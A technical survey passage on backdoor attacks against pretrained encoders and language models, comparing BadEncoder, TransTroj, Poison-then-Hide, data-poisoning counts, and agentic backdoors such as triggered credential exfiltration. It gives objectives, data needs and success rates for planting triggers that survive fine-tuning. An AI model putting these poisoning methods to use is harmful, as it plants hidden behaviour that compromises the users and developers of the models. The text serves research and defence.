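A victim who wants a classifier puts a small network, the classification head, on top of the encoder. In the simplest case, the head has a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class $k$, and an input $x$ gets the label of the class with the highest score:

$$f(x)=\arg\max_k\;\big(w_k\cdot F(x)+b_k\big)$$

The attacker controls the encoder $F$, but the victim's training sets the weights of the head. The same copy of BERT might become a spam filter with two classes or a news sorter with four, so the attacker has no $y_t$ to put in the trigger term of the basic objective.

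The attacker can make the encoder give every triggered input the same representation $v$, instead of choosing a target label. Any head added to that encoder then gives all triggered inputs the same label. The attacker doesn't know which label that will be, and if the victim also trains the encoder, triggered inputs may stop producing $v$.

### A representation chosen without a task

In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) chose $v$ without regard to any task. Their attacker has BERT's parameters and general text but knows nothing about what the victim will use BERT for. BERT puts a special token at the start of each text, and classifiers usually read only that token's representation, a list of 768 numbers. The attack trains BERT to make this list equal $v$, a fixed list such as 768 ones, whenever the text contains the trigger.

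Let $F_i(x)$ be the representation of token $i$, with $i=0$ for the special token, and let $F^0$ be a frozen copy of the original model. The attacker minimises

$$\sum_{x\in S}\sum_{i}\big\lVert F_i(x)-F^0_i(x)\big\rVert^2+\sum_{x\in P}\Big[\big\lVert F_0(T(x))-v\big\rVert^2+\sum_{i\neq 0}\big\lVert F_i(T(x))-F^0_i(T(x))\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first sum is a distillation loss on clean text $S$. The second moves the special token's representation to $v$ when the text contains the trigger and keeps the other tokens' representations unchanged. Every target comes from the frozen copy or $v$, so the text needs no labels.

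Shen and colleagues used 280,000 passages from WikiText-103 for nine triggers. Yang and colleagues also used this collection of Wikipedia articles in their data-free attack. Anyone can download it, and Shen and colleagues describe it as text on which BERT was originally trained. Their experiments don't show whether text unlike the pre-training data would work as well.

Unlike Yang and colleagues' attack, this one mainly changes the layers that process the words and hardly changes the trigger's embedding. When the original embeddings were restored, triggered text still produced the same representation, with a cosine similarity of 1.00.

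### Which label the trigger reaches

With two classes, the label depends only on the difference between their scores, and it is "positive" when that difference is above zero. The difference is $w\cdot v+b$ for a trigger with representation $v$, and $-w\cdot v+b$ for a second trigger with the opposite representation, $-v$. If $w\cdot v=3$ and $b=1$, the two results are 4 and −2, and the attacker has one trigger for each label. If $w\cdot v=0.5$ and $b=1$, they are 1.5 and 0.5, and both triggers produce "positive". The pair covers both labels whenever $w\cdot v$ is larger than $b$ in absolute value, but the victim's training determines both values.

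For tasks with more classes, Shen and colleagues planted several triggers with widely spaced representations and counted how many of the victim's labels at least one trigger could produce. They tried two arrangements. In the stepped arrangement, the first trigger's representation is all −1, and each further trigger changes one more block of numbers to 1. In the other, the representation has three blocks, each either all 1 or all −1, giving eight combinations. The table shows the average percentage of labels covered over ten runs.

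| Victim's dataset | Classes | Nine triggers, stepped | Eight triggers, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75 | 95 |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5 | 90 |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

The second arrangement covers more labels, possibly because it includes the opposite of every representation, while the first has only one pair of opposites. Eight triggers can cover at most eight of the nine YouTube labels, or 89%. With 16 triggers, coverage on YouTube rose to 82%.

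An attacker who knows nothing about the task can therefore still change the model's answers, but can't choose the answers in advance. The attacker has to send triggered inputs to the finished model to find out which label each trigger produces. If no trigger produces the label the attacker wants, the attack can only cause errors. This limit hardly matters for a spam filter, which has only two labels, because the attacker needs just one trigger that produces "not spam".

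Shen and colleagues doubted that a plain success rate suits attacks on text, because an attacker can insert a trigger several times and long texts need more insertions. They measured the average number of insertions needed to change the model's answer to the trigger's label. The next table compares their attack with RIPPLe plus embedding surgery. The RIPPLe attacker had access to SST-2, and each victim fine-tuned on up to 8,000 examples.

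| Victim's task | Shen and colleagues, general text | RIPPLe with surgery, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 1.30 | 2.35 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 1.53 | 4.03 |
| Offensive posts (OffensEval) | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Abusive posts (Twitter) | 1.14 | 6.27 |
| Spam (Enron) | 5.02 | 9.30 |
| Spam (Lingspam) | 6.17 | 8.85 |

The attacker who knew nothing about the task needed fewer insertions everywhere except on SST-2, where both attackers needed the same number. But film reviews are the wrong proxy data for attacking an abuse or spam filter. Kurita and colleagues' attack nearly always worked on toxicity when it had proxy data for the right task. The comparison is fairest for the product reviews and long film reviews, where SST-2 is a reasonable proxy.

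An attacker who doesn't know the task may also pick a poor trigger word. When the victim fine-tuned on product reviews, changing the model's answer took 8.4 insertions of "great" or 14.8 of "bad", but only 1.72 of "the" in a similar test. "The" appeared 40,124 times in the victim's data, so a trigger word's frequent appearance there did not erase the backdoor. Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes how the model treats words that matter for the task but has little effect on how it treats other words.

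### Reference images of a chosen class

An attacker who wants a particular label can take $v$ from examples with that label. In *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), an attack on image encoders, the attacker picks a target class and collects ordinary pictures of it, called reference inputs. If the victim's task includes the class, the head learns to give that class's label to representations like those of the reference inputs, and triggered pictures get the same label.

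Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, restate the objective, which in simplified form is

$$\max_{F}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\Big[\cos\big(F(T(x)),\,r\big)+\lambda\cos\big(F(x),\,F^0(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the target representation computed from the reference inputs, and $S$ is a set of unlabelled images. The first term pulls the representations of triggered images towards $r$, and the second is a distillation loss. The head doesn't appear in the objective, so the attacker can plant the backdoor before the victim chooses a task.

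Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, use nearly the same objective in an attack called TransTroj, but choose the trigger differently. BadEncoder's trigger is a visible patch. TransTroj's is a faint change $t$ to every pixel, of at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Before altering the encoder at all, the attacker computes the $t$ that brings triggered pictures as close as possible to the reference pictures in the original encoder:

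$$\max_t\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\cos\big(F^0(x+t),\,r\big)$$

The attacker needs the parameters of a clean encoder, a collection of unlabelled pictures and about ten reference pictures for each target class. The main tests used 50,000 unlabelled pictures, but just over 10,000 were enough. The representation $r$ is an average because a single reference picture can fail. With a particular photograph of a dog as the only reference, the attack succeeded only 6.43% of the time, and the victim's model couldn't recognise that photograph as a dog.

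The attacker in Wang, Liu and colleagues' paper doesn't need to know the victim's dataset, but does have to guess one class in the victim's task, because the attack produces the chosen label only if the task includes that class. The paper describes this attacker as having no prior knowledge of the downstream task. A single backdoor aimed at "sunflower" worked in three datasets that include sunflowers, with success rates between 98.68% and 100%. An attacker unsure of the task can also plant several triggers. Five planted at once, each for a class in a different dataset, all worked more than 98% of the time.

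TransTroj and Shen and colleagues' attack each require something of the attacker that the other does not. A TransTroj attacker must guess the victim's classes and have pictures that match, but knows in advance which label the trigger will produce. Shen and colleagues' attacker doesn't have to guess, but must query the finished model to choose a label.

The victim may also want something other than a classifier. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attacks image models that the victim adapts to detect or outline objects. A detector labels regions of a picture, so the attacker wants it to draw a false box around the trigger and label it as the target class. In the paper's main setting, the attacker can add a few poisoned pictures to the model's original training data. In another, the attacker fine-tunes a clean public model on a small number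 of poisoned pictures. The trigger has textures typical of the target class, and the model learns it without a background because a detector has to respond to the trigger rather than to the whole picture. Shen and colleagues met a similar problem with a task that labels every word as a name or not. They had to fix the representations of all the tokens, after which the share of names the model labelled correctly fell from 98.47% to 0%.

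### When the victim trains every layer

Two inputs with the same representation get the same label only as long as the encoder keeps producing that representation. The encoder doesn't change if the victim trains only the head. *BadEncoder* presents the encoder as a fixed feature extractor, and Wang, Hasan and colleagues give the attack's success rate as 99%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the victim trains every layer for 20 passes over the data. They used three encoders and six tasks: four datasets of object pictures (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256), one of traffic signs, and one of cat and dog breeds. NeuBA, an earlier attack, ties triggers to fixed representations, much as Shen and colleagues' attack does. Each cell gives the lowest and highest success rates across the six tasks, in per cent.

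| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 1.04–81.28 | 3.81–75.14 | 0.06–0.41 |
| NeuBA | 2.92–13.74 | 48.69–63.88 | 56.30–81.95 |
| TransTroj | 98.68–100 | 91.47–100 | 99.36–100 |

Full fine-tuning erased most of BadEncoder's effect, leaving it with a success rate below 10% in 13 of the 18 cases. With ResNet-18 and VGG-11, it worked best on the pet breeds, the task with the smallest training set (3,680 pictures), so the victim's training made the fewest changes there. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern for text. Their triggers kept most of their effect when the victim fine-tuned on tens of thousands of reviews, weakened at about 128,000 and stopped working at 512,000. Repeating the same data up to 25 times weakened the triggers much less.

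TransTroj seems to last because it computes a trigger that already places pictures close to the target class in the original encoder, and training on the victim's own pictures of that class helps keep that region together. A patch lacks this support. When the researchers used a patch instead of the computed trigger and changed nothing else, the success rate for "sunflower" fell from 100% to 68.84% on CIFAR-100, from 98.68% to 10.94% on Caltech 101 and from 98.79% to 6.29% on Caltech 256. As in Lv and colleagues' work, access to the parameters made up for missing data, in this case data about the victim's later training.

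The claim that any public pictures will do is less well supported. The unlabelled pictures came from ImageNet, and the three encoders in the table were also pre-trained on ImageNet, so the attacker in those tests had a sample of the pre-training data. CLIP is better evidence because it learned from pictures and text collected from the internet, and TransTroj still succeeded at least 98.85% of the time after full fine-tuning on three tasks. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within a point of an unaltered encoder's, but VGG-11 and ViT each lost about 3.5 points on the pet breeds task.

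A backdoor's success can depend heavily on which layers the victim trains. The older Latent Backdoor Attack (2019) ties the trigger to the target class's representation inside the model and assumes that the victim leaves the earlier layers unchanged. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing the paper that introduced the attack, that its success rate falls from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tunes all layers. In *Poison-then-Hide*'s own test with 45 classes, the attack's success rate was 2.26%, almost exactly the one in 45 that a model without a backdoor would score by the usual count.

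### Anticipating the task

The Poison-then-Hide attack is designed for victims who train every layer. The attacker never sees the victim's data or settings, but must anticipate the kind of task and the target class and have a matching labelled dataset. Jin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who expects the victim to detect pneumonia and collects some chest X-rays from a public source. They don't claim that the attack transfers to unrelated tasks.

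The attacker uses this proxy data twice. First, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of the clean encoder on it, as the victim might, and computes one trigger $t$ that works on all of them. If $f_1,\dots,f_K$ are the fine-tuned copies, the trigger has to make

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathcal{L}\big(f_k(x+t),\,y_t\big)$$

small. The main experiments used ten copies, and in a separate test one copy gave unreliable results while five did about as well as more. Next, the attacker trains the encoder on the proxy data with its correct labels, mixed with a small share of triggered pictures labelled as the target. A distillation loss and a penalty on changing the parameters preserve what the encoder could do before. A final stage conceals the backdoor until the victim has fine-tuned the model.

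The four attacks on encoders ask for different things:

| Attack | What the attacker must guess | Data | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Nothing | Unlabelled general text | Known only after the victim's training |
| BadEncoder | One class in the victim's task | Unlabelled pictures and reference inputs | Chosen in advance |
| TransTroj | One class in the victim's task | Unlabelled pictures and about ten reference pictures | Chosen in advance |
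| Poison-then-Hide | The kind of task and one of its classes | Labelled proxy data | Chosen in advance |

Jin and colleagues tested the attack with two collections of aerial photographs. The attacker had RESISC, which has 45 classes, and the victim fine-tuned all the parameters of a ResNet-50 on UC Merced, which has 21. Both collections include the target class, "parking lot". After fine-tuning, the trigger worked on 94.1% of the victim's test pictures, and clean accuracy was 89.0%.

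That figure is an average over five runs that varied little. The paper also reports ten runs of the same comparison that averaged 85.8%, with a confidence interval of 14 points either way, so some of those runs must have gone much worse. The attack was weaker on other encoders, reaching 61.0% on CLIP and 55.8% on DINOv2, another general image encoder.

The researchers attribute the survival partly to the correct labels. Before concealment, the poisoned encoder classified 92.2% of clean RESISC pictures correctly. Among versions saved at different stages of training, those that did better on clean pictures tended to keep a stronger backdoor after the victim's fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). The researchers think this is because the backdoor then shares features with the task, and the victim's training tends to preserve features that are useful for the task. Learning the task isn't enough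 by itself. A model poisoned with Hibernated Backdoor, a 2022 attack that aligns the clean and poisoning gradients, also learned the task fairly well, with 68.1% accuracy, but the attack's success rate was only 12.3% after fine-tuning.

The comparison leaves out TransTroj, which reported success rates above 90% under full fine-tuning without labelled data. It is therefore unclear whether attackers generally need labels for a backdoor to survive full fine-tuning, or only when they use this method.

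### How the count changes the result

The usual attack success rate in Jin and colleagues' paper covers all triggered inputs, including those that belong to the target class. They also report a stricter rate, which counts an input only if the trigger changed the model's answer:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{flip}}=\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y_t\ \text{and}\ f(T(x))=y_t\;\big|\;y\neq y_t\big]$$

This leaves out the target class, as Turner and colleagues do, and inputs that the model had already misclassified as the target. The table gives both rates for ResNet-50 after full fine-tuning. In Camelyon17, the model classifies small images of tissue by whether they contain a tumour, and the target is "no tumour". FAB is the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues that simulates the victim's fine-tuning, here applied to images.

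| Attack | UC Merced, usual | UC Merced, stricter | Camelyon17, usual | Camelyon17, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 94.1 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 71.8 |
| FAB | 25.3 | 17.9 | 87.8 | 58.3 |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 19.0 | 12.3 | 88.3 | 63.3 |
| Latent Backdoor | 5.4 | 0.1 | 57.0 | 1.9 |

The Latent Backdoor Attack worked on 57.0% of the tissue images by the usual count but only 1.9% by the stricter one, so the trigger had almost no effect. The rest comes from the classifier's ordinary behaviour. Suppose half of the images contain a tumour, and the model recognises 90% of the healthy ones but misses 24% of the tumours. Its accuracy is then 83%, as in this experiment, and it labels 57% of all images "no tumour" without any trigger.

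Excluding healthy tissue, the target class, from the success rate would not have fixed this. The model in the example already classifies 24% of the tumours as healthy, and all of those would still count as successes. When a model is inaccurate and there are few classes, a reader needs to know what it predicted without the trigger.

If the 21 classes in UC Merced are equally common, leaving out the target class, parking lots, lowers Poison-then-Hide's rate only from 94.1% to about 93.8%. The stricter rate is 87.5%, so the model must have labelled roughly 6% of the other pictures "parking lot" without the trigger. The same calculation gives about 1% for the Latent attack. Poison-then-Hide's backdoor therefore seems to affect clean pictures too. The model's accuracy of 89.0% does not reveal this, because the models from the other attacks scored about the same.

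How success is counted can also affect the comparison between two attacks. On Camelyon17, Poison-then-Hide leads Hibernated Backdoor by less than four points in the usual rate and by more than eight in the stricter one. When the victim's test images came from the same hospitals as its training images, the usual rates were 97.8% for Poison-then-Hide, 97.4% for FAB and 97.3% for Hibernated Backdoor. The three were also within two points of each other on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The new attack's large advantage on ResNet-50 is on the aerial photographs.

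### Matching labels are not enough

UC Merced and RESISC contain the same kind of picture. Jin and colleagues also tested a case where the attacker's and victim's datasets had exactly the same classes but different-looking pictures. The attacker had SVHN, and the victim fine-tuned on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The target class was the digit 2 in both datasets.

The backdoor disappeared when the victim fine-tuned and tested the model on handwritten digits instead of the house numbers the attacker had used, although the model read 99.39% of clean digits correctly. The stricter success rate, which excludes digits the model labels "2" even without the trigger, was 0.04%, compared with 45.22% when the victim also used house numbers. The usual success rate for handwritten digits was 10.37%, but the model labelled 10.32% of them "2" without the trigger. Guessing the task and all of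 its labels did not help this attacker because the trigger depended on features of photographs that handwritten digits lack.

The amount of proxy data mattered far less. Against a victim who fine-tuned on about 600,000 house numbers, the attack's usual success rate was 55.3% with 3,000 proxy house numbers and 51.8% with 73,000. In a single run, the rate was 55.0% when the victim trained only a small adapter with 2.54% of the parameters.

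Having the victim's own pictures can be a disadvantage. In one experiment with RESISC, the researchers gave the victim correctly labelled copies of the pictures that the attacker had used with the trigger. With none of these copies, the attack's success rate after fine-tuning was 99.7%. With a quarter of them, it averaged 46.7% and varied widely between runs, and with all 919 it was zero. An attacker could avoid this conflict by using separate pictures of the same kind instead of taking them from the victim's dataset. This is a weakness of one attack and not a general rule, since RIPPLe worked well when the attacker and victim both used SST-2.

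## Attackers who supply data but cannot see the model

The attackers in the previous section all changed a model that the victim then trained. A data supplier only contributes training examples, while the victim holds the parameters and runs the fine-tuning. This attacker can't compute gradients on the victim's model or use its outputs as labels, as white-box attackers with substitute data do. But the attacker's data only has to teach the trigger, because the victim's own examples preserve clean performance. The victim's fine-tuning also plants the backdoor, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive later training unless the victim adds another stage.

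### Reading, altering and adding

Papers often say that such an attacker "controls part of the training data", which can mean any of three powers. Suppose the company with the face-recognition lock keeps a folder of staff photographs. Someone who finds the folder open can read it. A contractor who labels the photographs can alter existing examples. A new employee who sends in a portrait can add an example without seeing any of the others.

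You can't tell from the number of poisoned examples which of these powers an attack needs. An attacker who alters 20 of 50,000 images and one who adds 20 new images both poison about 0.04% of the dataset, but the first needs write access to it and the second only needs the victim to accept a contribution. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that attackers like these, who don't control training, usually poison at most 5% of the data to avoid alerting the model's builder, while a malicious builder can poison as much as they like.

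### Choosing which images to alter

*Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls a black-box attack, in which the attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture, parameters or training procedure. The attacker does have the complete clean training set, and can alter and relabel images in it before the victim trains on it.

Their method, DFCS, decides which images to alter. A public image encoder turns every image outside the target class into a list of features. DFCS sorts these lists into as many clusters as there are images to alter, and picks the image nearest the centre of each cluster. The attacker adds the trigger to the chosen images and gives them the target label. The goal is a small coverage error,

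$$\Delta(S)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\min_{s\in S}\lVert h_i-h_s\rVert^2,$$

where $C$ is the set of candidate images, $S$ the chosen ones and $h_i$ the features of image $i$. The error is the average squared distance from a candidate to the nearest chosen image. If all 20 chosen images showed white lorries, it would be large, and the model might not learn to respond to the trigger on a picture of a frog.

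The table compares average attack success rates (in per cent) for DFCS and random choice over five runs, excluding images from the target class. The patch is the *BadNets* trigger, and the blended trigger covers the whole image.

| Dataset and trigger | Images altered | Random choice | DFCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 20 (0.04%) | 81.22 | 98.32 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 20 (0.04%) | 87.30 | 96.40 |
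| Tiny-ImageNet, patch | 150 (0.15%) | 83.79 | 93.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, blended | 100 (0.10%) | 93.25 | 98.19 |
| Imagenette, patch | 23 (0.25%) | 68.34 | 96.10 |
| Imagenette, blended | 94 (1.00%) | 86.31 | 94.97 |

The random column shows results for a weaker attacker, who can alter 20 images but doesn't need to read the other 49,980. This attacker already succeeds most of the time. Reading the whole dataset raises the success rate by 5 to 28 percentage points, and some of that gain comes from a better mix of classes. On CIFAR-10 with the patch, choosing images at random but taking as many from each class as DFCS did gave a success rate of about 87%.

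The result also depended on the victim's training settings, which the attacker doesn't control. With the patch on CIFAR-10, DFCS succeeded 92.6% to 98.3% of the time when the victim used one common training algorithm (SGD) and 86.3% to 91.8% with another (Adam). All these tests altered the victim's own images, so they don't show how well an outsider would do by adding 20 pictures from elsewhere.

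### Contributed instructions and fine-tuning services

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on instruction data, which pairs requests with good responses. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys several attacks that mix malicious examples into this data. In one, Wan and colleagues (2023) made Google's language model T5 misclassify texts that contained a chosen phrase. The attacker has to know roughly what kind of task the data is for. The victim chooses the rest of the data, the order of the examples and the learning rate, and can read every contribution before using it.

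A customer of a fine-tuning service also never sees the model's parameters, but has more control over the training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. They knew the required file format, chose every example, and set the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate. They did not know whether the service updated all the parameters or only a small set of added ones.

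The customer therefore knows the format, the task and the whole mixture, unlike a contributor. But a malicious customer's backdoor is only in their own copy of the model, and they must still get other people to use that copy. If an honest customer uploads some data that came from an attacker, that attacker knows no more than any other contributor.

The provider can read the entire upload and test the finished model. Yet in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, the service trained on poisoned examples that contained harmful answers in plain text. Reading examples one at a time is also not always enough, because Li and colleagues found in tests for their survey of fine-tuning security that entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. They don't count this as a backdoor because it needs no trigger.

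An attacker can plant a backdoor without knowing the victim's chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, study an attacker who can only add documents to the pre-training data and doesn't know the template, the architecture or the rest of the data. They pre-trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of which 0.1% were poisoned, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run the attacker's command when the trigger appeared.

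Some of the poisoned documents were example conversations in 32 public templates, none of which was the victim's. Others described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, and these worked at least as well in every comparison. With prose documents, the largest model's success rate was 92.7% when the trigger was a type of file path and 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. These rates overstate how often the agent runs the command, because a prompt counts as a success if the agent runs it in any of 32 attempts. An agent that ran the command in 8% of independent attempts would score 93%.

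### A fixed count or a fixed percentage

Researchers used to measure the attacker's data as a percentage of the dataset. If a backdoor needs 1% of the fine-tuning data, the attacker must supply 10 examples out of 1,000 but 1,000 out of 100,000, so a larger dataset protects the victim. If the backdoor needs 50 examples regardless of dataset size, a larger dataset gives no protection, even though the required percentage falls from 5% to 0.05%.

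Souly and colleagues tested which description is right. In their main experiments, they pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models also got more data, so to separate the effect of model size from that of data amount, the researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

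They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output. A rise of 50 indicates noticeably damaged text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The next table shows what this means for the attacker. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last column gives the number of documents of this length needed to make up 0.1% of the data, the share that an earlier study of pre-training attacks assumed.

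| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean data.

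The share of poisoned data still affects performance on clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the pre-training data without planting a backdoor. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it has trained. A fixed number of poisoned documents therefore does less general damage in a larger dataset, even if the backdoor works just as well.

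### How many examples fine-tuning takes

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but answer them when a trigger followed. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate. For every poisoned example, each dataset also contained an example of a harmful request without the trigger being refused. A real attacker would have to supply these refusals too, unless the victim's data already included them.

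On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they planted a backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German. For datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to these results, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{ASR}\approx\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

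According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 32 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and 37 when $n$ is 100,000. Both numbers are lower than those in the experiments, perhaps because the published 0.9 is rounded. The formula is therefore a better guide to how slowly the number of examples needed grows with $n$ than to the number itself. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data equally well.

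The victim's training settings had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The order of the examples also mattered. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first, later training on clean data eventually removed the backdoor. When they came last, 100 were enough to plant the backdoor but 20 were not, and even 100 had little effect if the learning rate fell during training. An attacker who only supplies data controls neither the learning rate nor the order, and has to rely on the victim to shuffle the data.

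*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a similar threshold, about 50 poisoned examples, for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Above that threshold, the success rate levelled off at around 80%. In another experiment, a model that had passed the threshold answered triggered requests with the single word "Sure" and stopped, so it had learned the backdoor without producing anything harmful.

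Other behaviours take far more examples. *SilentCall*, which assumes an attacker who controls the training, reports 161 runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean conversations separately. The backdoor, an extra command that sends out the user's credentials, never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. Success rates of at least 90% became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. This supports the view that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the data, but the number is more than ten times as high as for switching to German. Results near the threshold depended heavily on chance, with success rates between 23% and 99.7% in four runs on the same data.

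The number of poisoned examples needed also varies within a single study. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that, on one task, 100 poisoned examples gave a success rate of at least 99% in two scenarios, while 200 gave less than 8% in three others. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number changes little as the dataset grows, if the behaviour, model and training settings stay the same. An attacker can't assume that a number that works in one setting will work in another.

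### Why the clean data still matters

A supplier who knows how many poisoned examples the backdoor needs may still fail because they don't know what else is in the training data. In the *SilentCall* runs, clean examples tied the behaviour to the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor ran the malicious command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When there were fewer clean examples than poisoned ones, only 7 of 27 did. Most suppliers will add far fewer poisoned examples than there are clean ones, but a supplier to a small dataset might not.

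The kind of clean data can matter more than the amount. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the effect, which would be unexpected if only the number of poisoned examples mattered. The backdoor made a model answer in German, and the clean examples were number sequences. Mixing general instruction data into the number sequences weakened the backdoor, and when instruction data replaced them entirely, the model never answered in German.

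### Larger models and later training

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the target behaviour in the 250-document experiments was gibberish and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples, and the *SilentCall* runs suggest that it can.

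They also found that later training can undo the attack. After planting the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, they fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor. The same fine-tuning brought the success rate close to zero on a model they had poisoned during pre-training. This test was hard on the backdoor because the new examples taught almost the exact opposite behavior. A victim who doesn't know what the attacker planted would include such examples only by luck.

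Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of ordinary clean training and worked more often in larger models. Its highest success rates required 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the largest model ran the command some of the time with 500,000 poisoned tokens, which was 0.0005% of the data and close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. Because all three models trained on the same amount of data, we can't tell from the experiment whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned tokens or a fixed share of the data.

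### Reading the data without changing anything

*Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CleanSheet, an attack that requires read access to part of the victim's training data but changes neither the data nor the model. An attacker can get this access simply by knowing that the victim used a public dataset.

A classifier that has learned to recognise elephants responds strongly to tusks and trunks, wherever they appear. CleanSheet looks for a patch that contains such features of the target class in concentrated form. The attacker trains several substitute models $f_1,\dots,f_c$ on the known data and computes one trigger that works on all of them. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

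$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\mathcal{L}\big(f_i((1-M)\odot x+M\odot\Delta),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\,D(M).$$

The mask $M$ marks the pixels that the trigger replaces, $\Delta$ holds their new values, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $D(M)$ penalises a conspicuous mask. During training, the most accurate substitute model serves as a teacher for the others, which helps them learn features that the victim's model is likely to share.

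With the complete training set, the trigger worked on average 98.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 models and 91.8% on traffic-sign models. For ImageNet, the attacker had only the images from 100 of the 1,000 classes, about 10% of the data. Ge and colleagues report an average of 70.31%, but this counts a success whenever the target is among the model's five most likely answers. If only the most likely answer counts, as for the other datasets, the average across their 15 ImageNet models is about 43%. When the attacker could use the victim's model to compute the trigger, the rate for one ImageNet model rose from 53.82% to 98.56%.

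The models that CleanSheet attacks were trained normally, so they have no backdoor in the usual sense, although Ge and colleagues say the trigger activates "natural backdoors". CleanSheet is closer to a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change to the input that misleads a model on many different pictures. Ge and colleagues object that such perturbations have to be faint and so exploit quirks of one model, while their patch uses features that many models learn. But that is a difference in how the attacker finds the pattern, and both attacks exploit what the model learned in normal training.

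## What weak assumptions mean for detection and repair

Keeping training data secret does not stop an attacker from planting a backdoor in a model whose parameters are public. Lv et al. planted backdoors with unrelated pictures, and Cao et al.'s DFBA attack used no data. In both cases, the attacker only had to read and change the parameters and get the altered copy to a victim. A developer may still have other good reasons to withhold private data.

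Secrecy helps more against other attacks. Keeping the parameters private also stops outsiders from reading or changing them. Attackers whose backdoor has to survive the victim's fine-tuning often do better with the victim's own data. Layerwise poisoning almost never worked against one spam filter unless the attacker had that filter's own emails. CleanSheet needs to read some of the training data. Secrecy doesn't stop data suppliers, because they don't need to see the parameters or the rest of the dataset.

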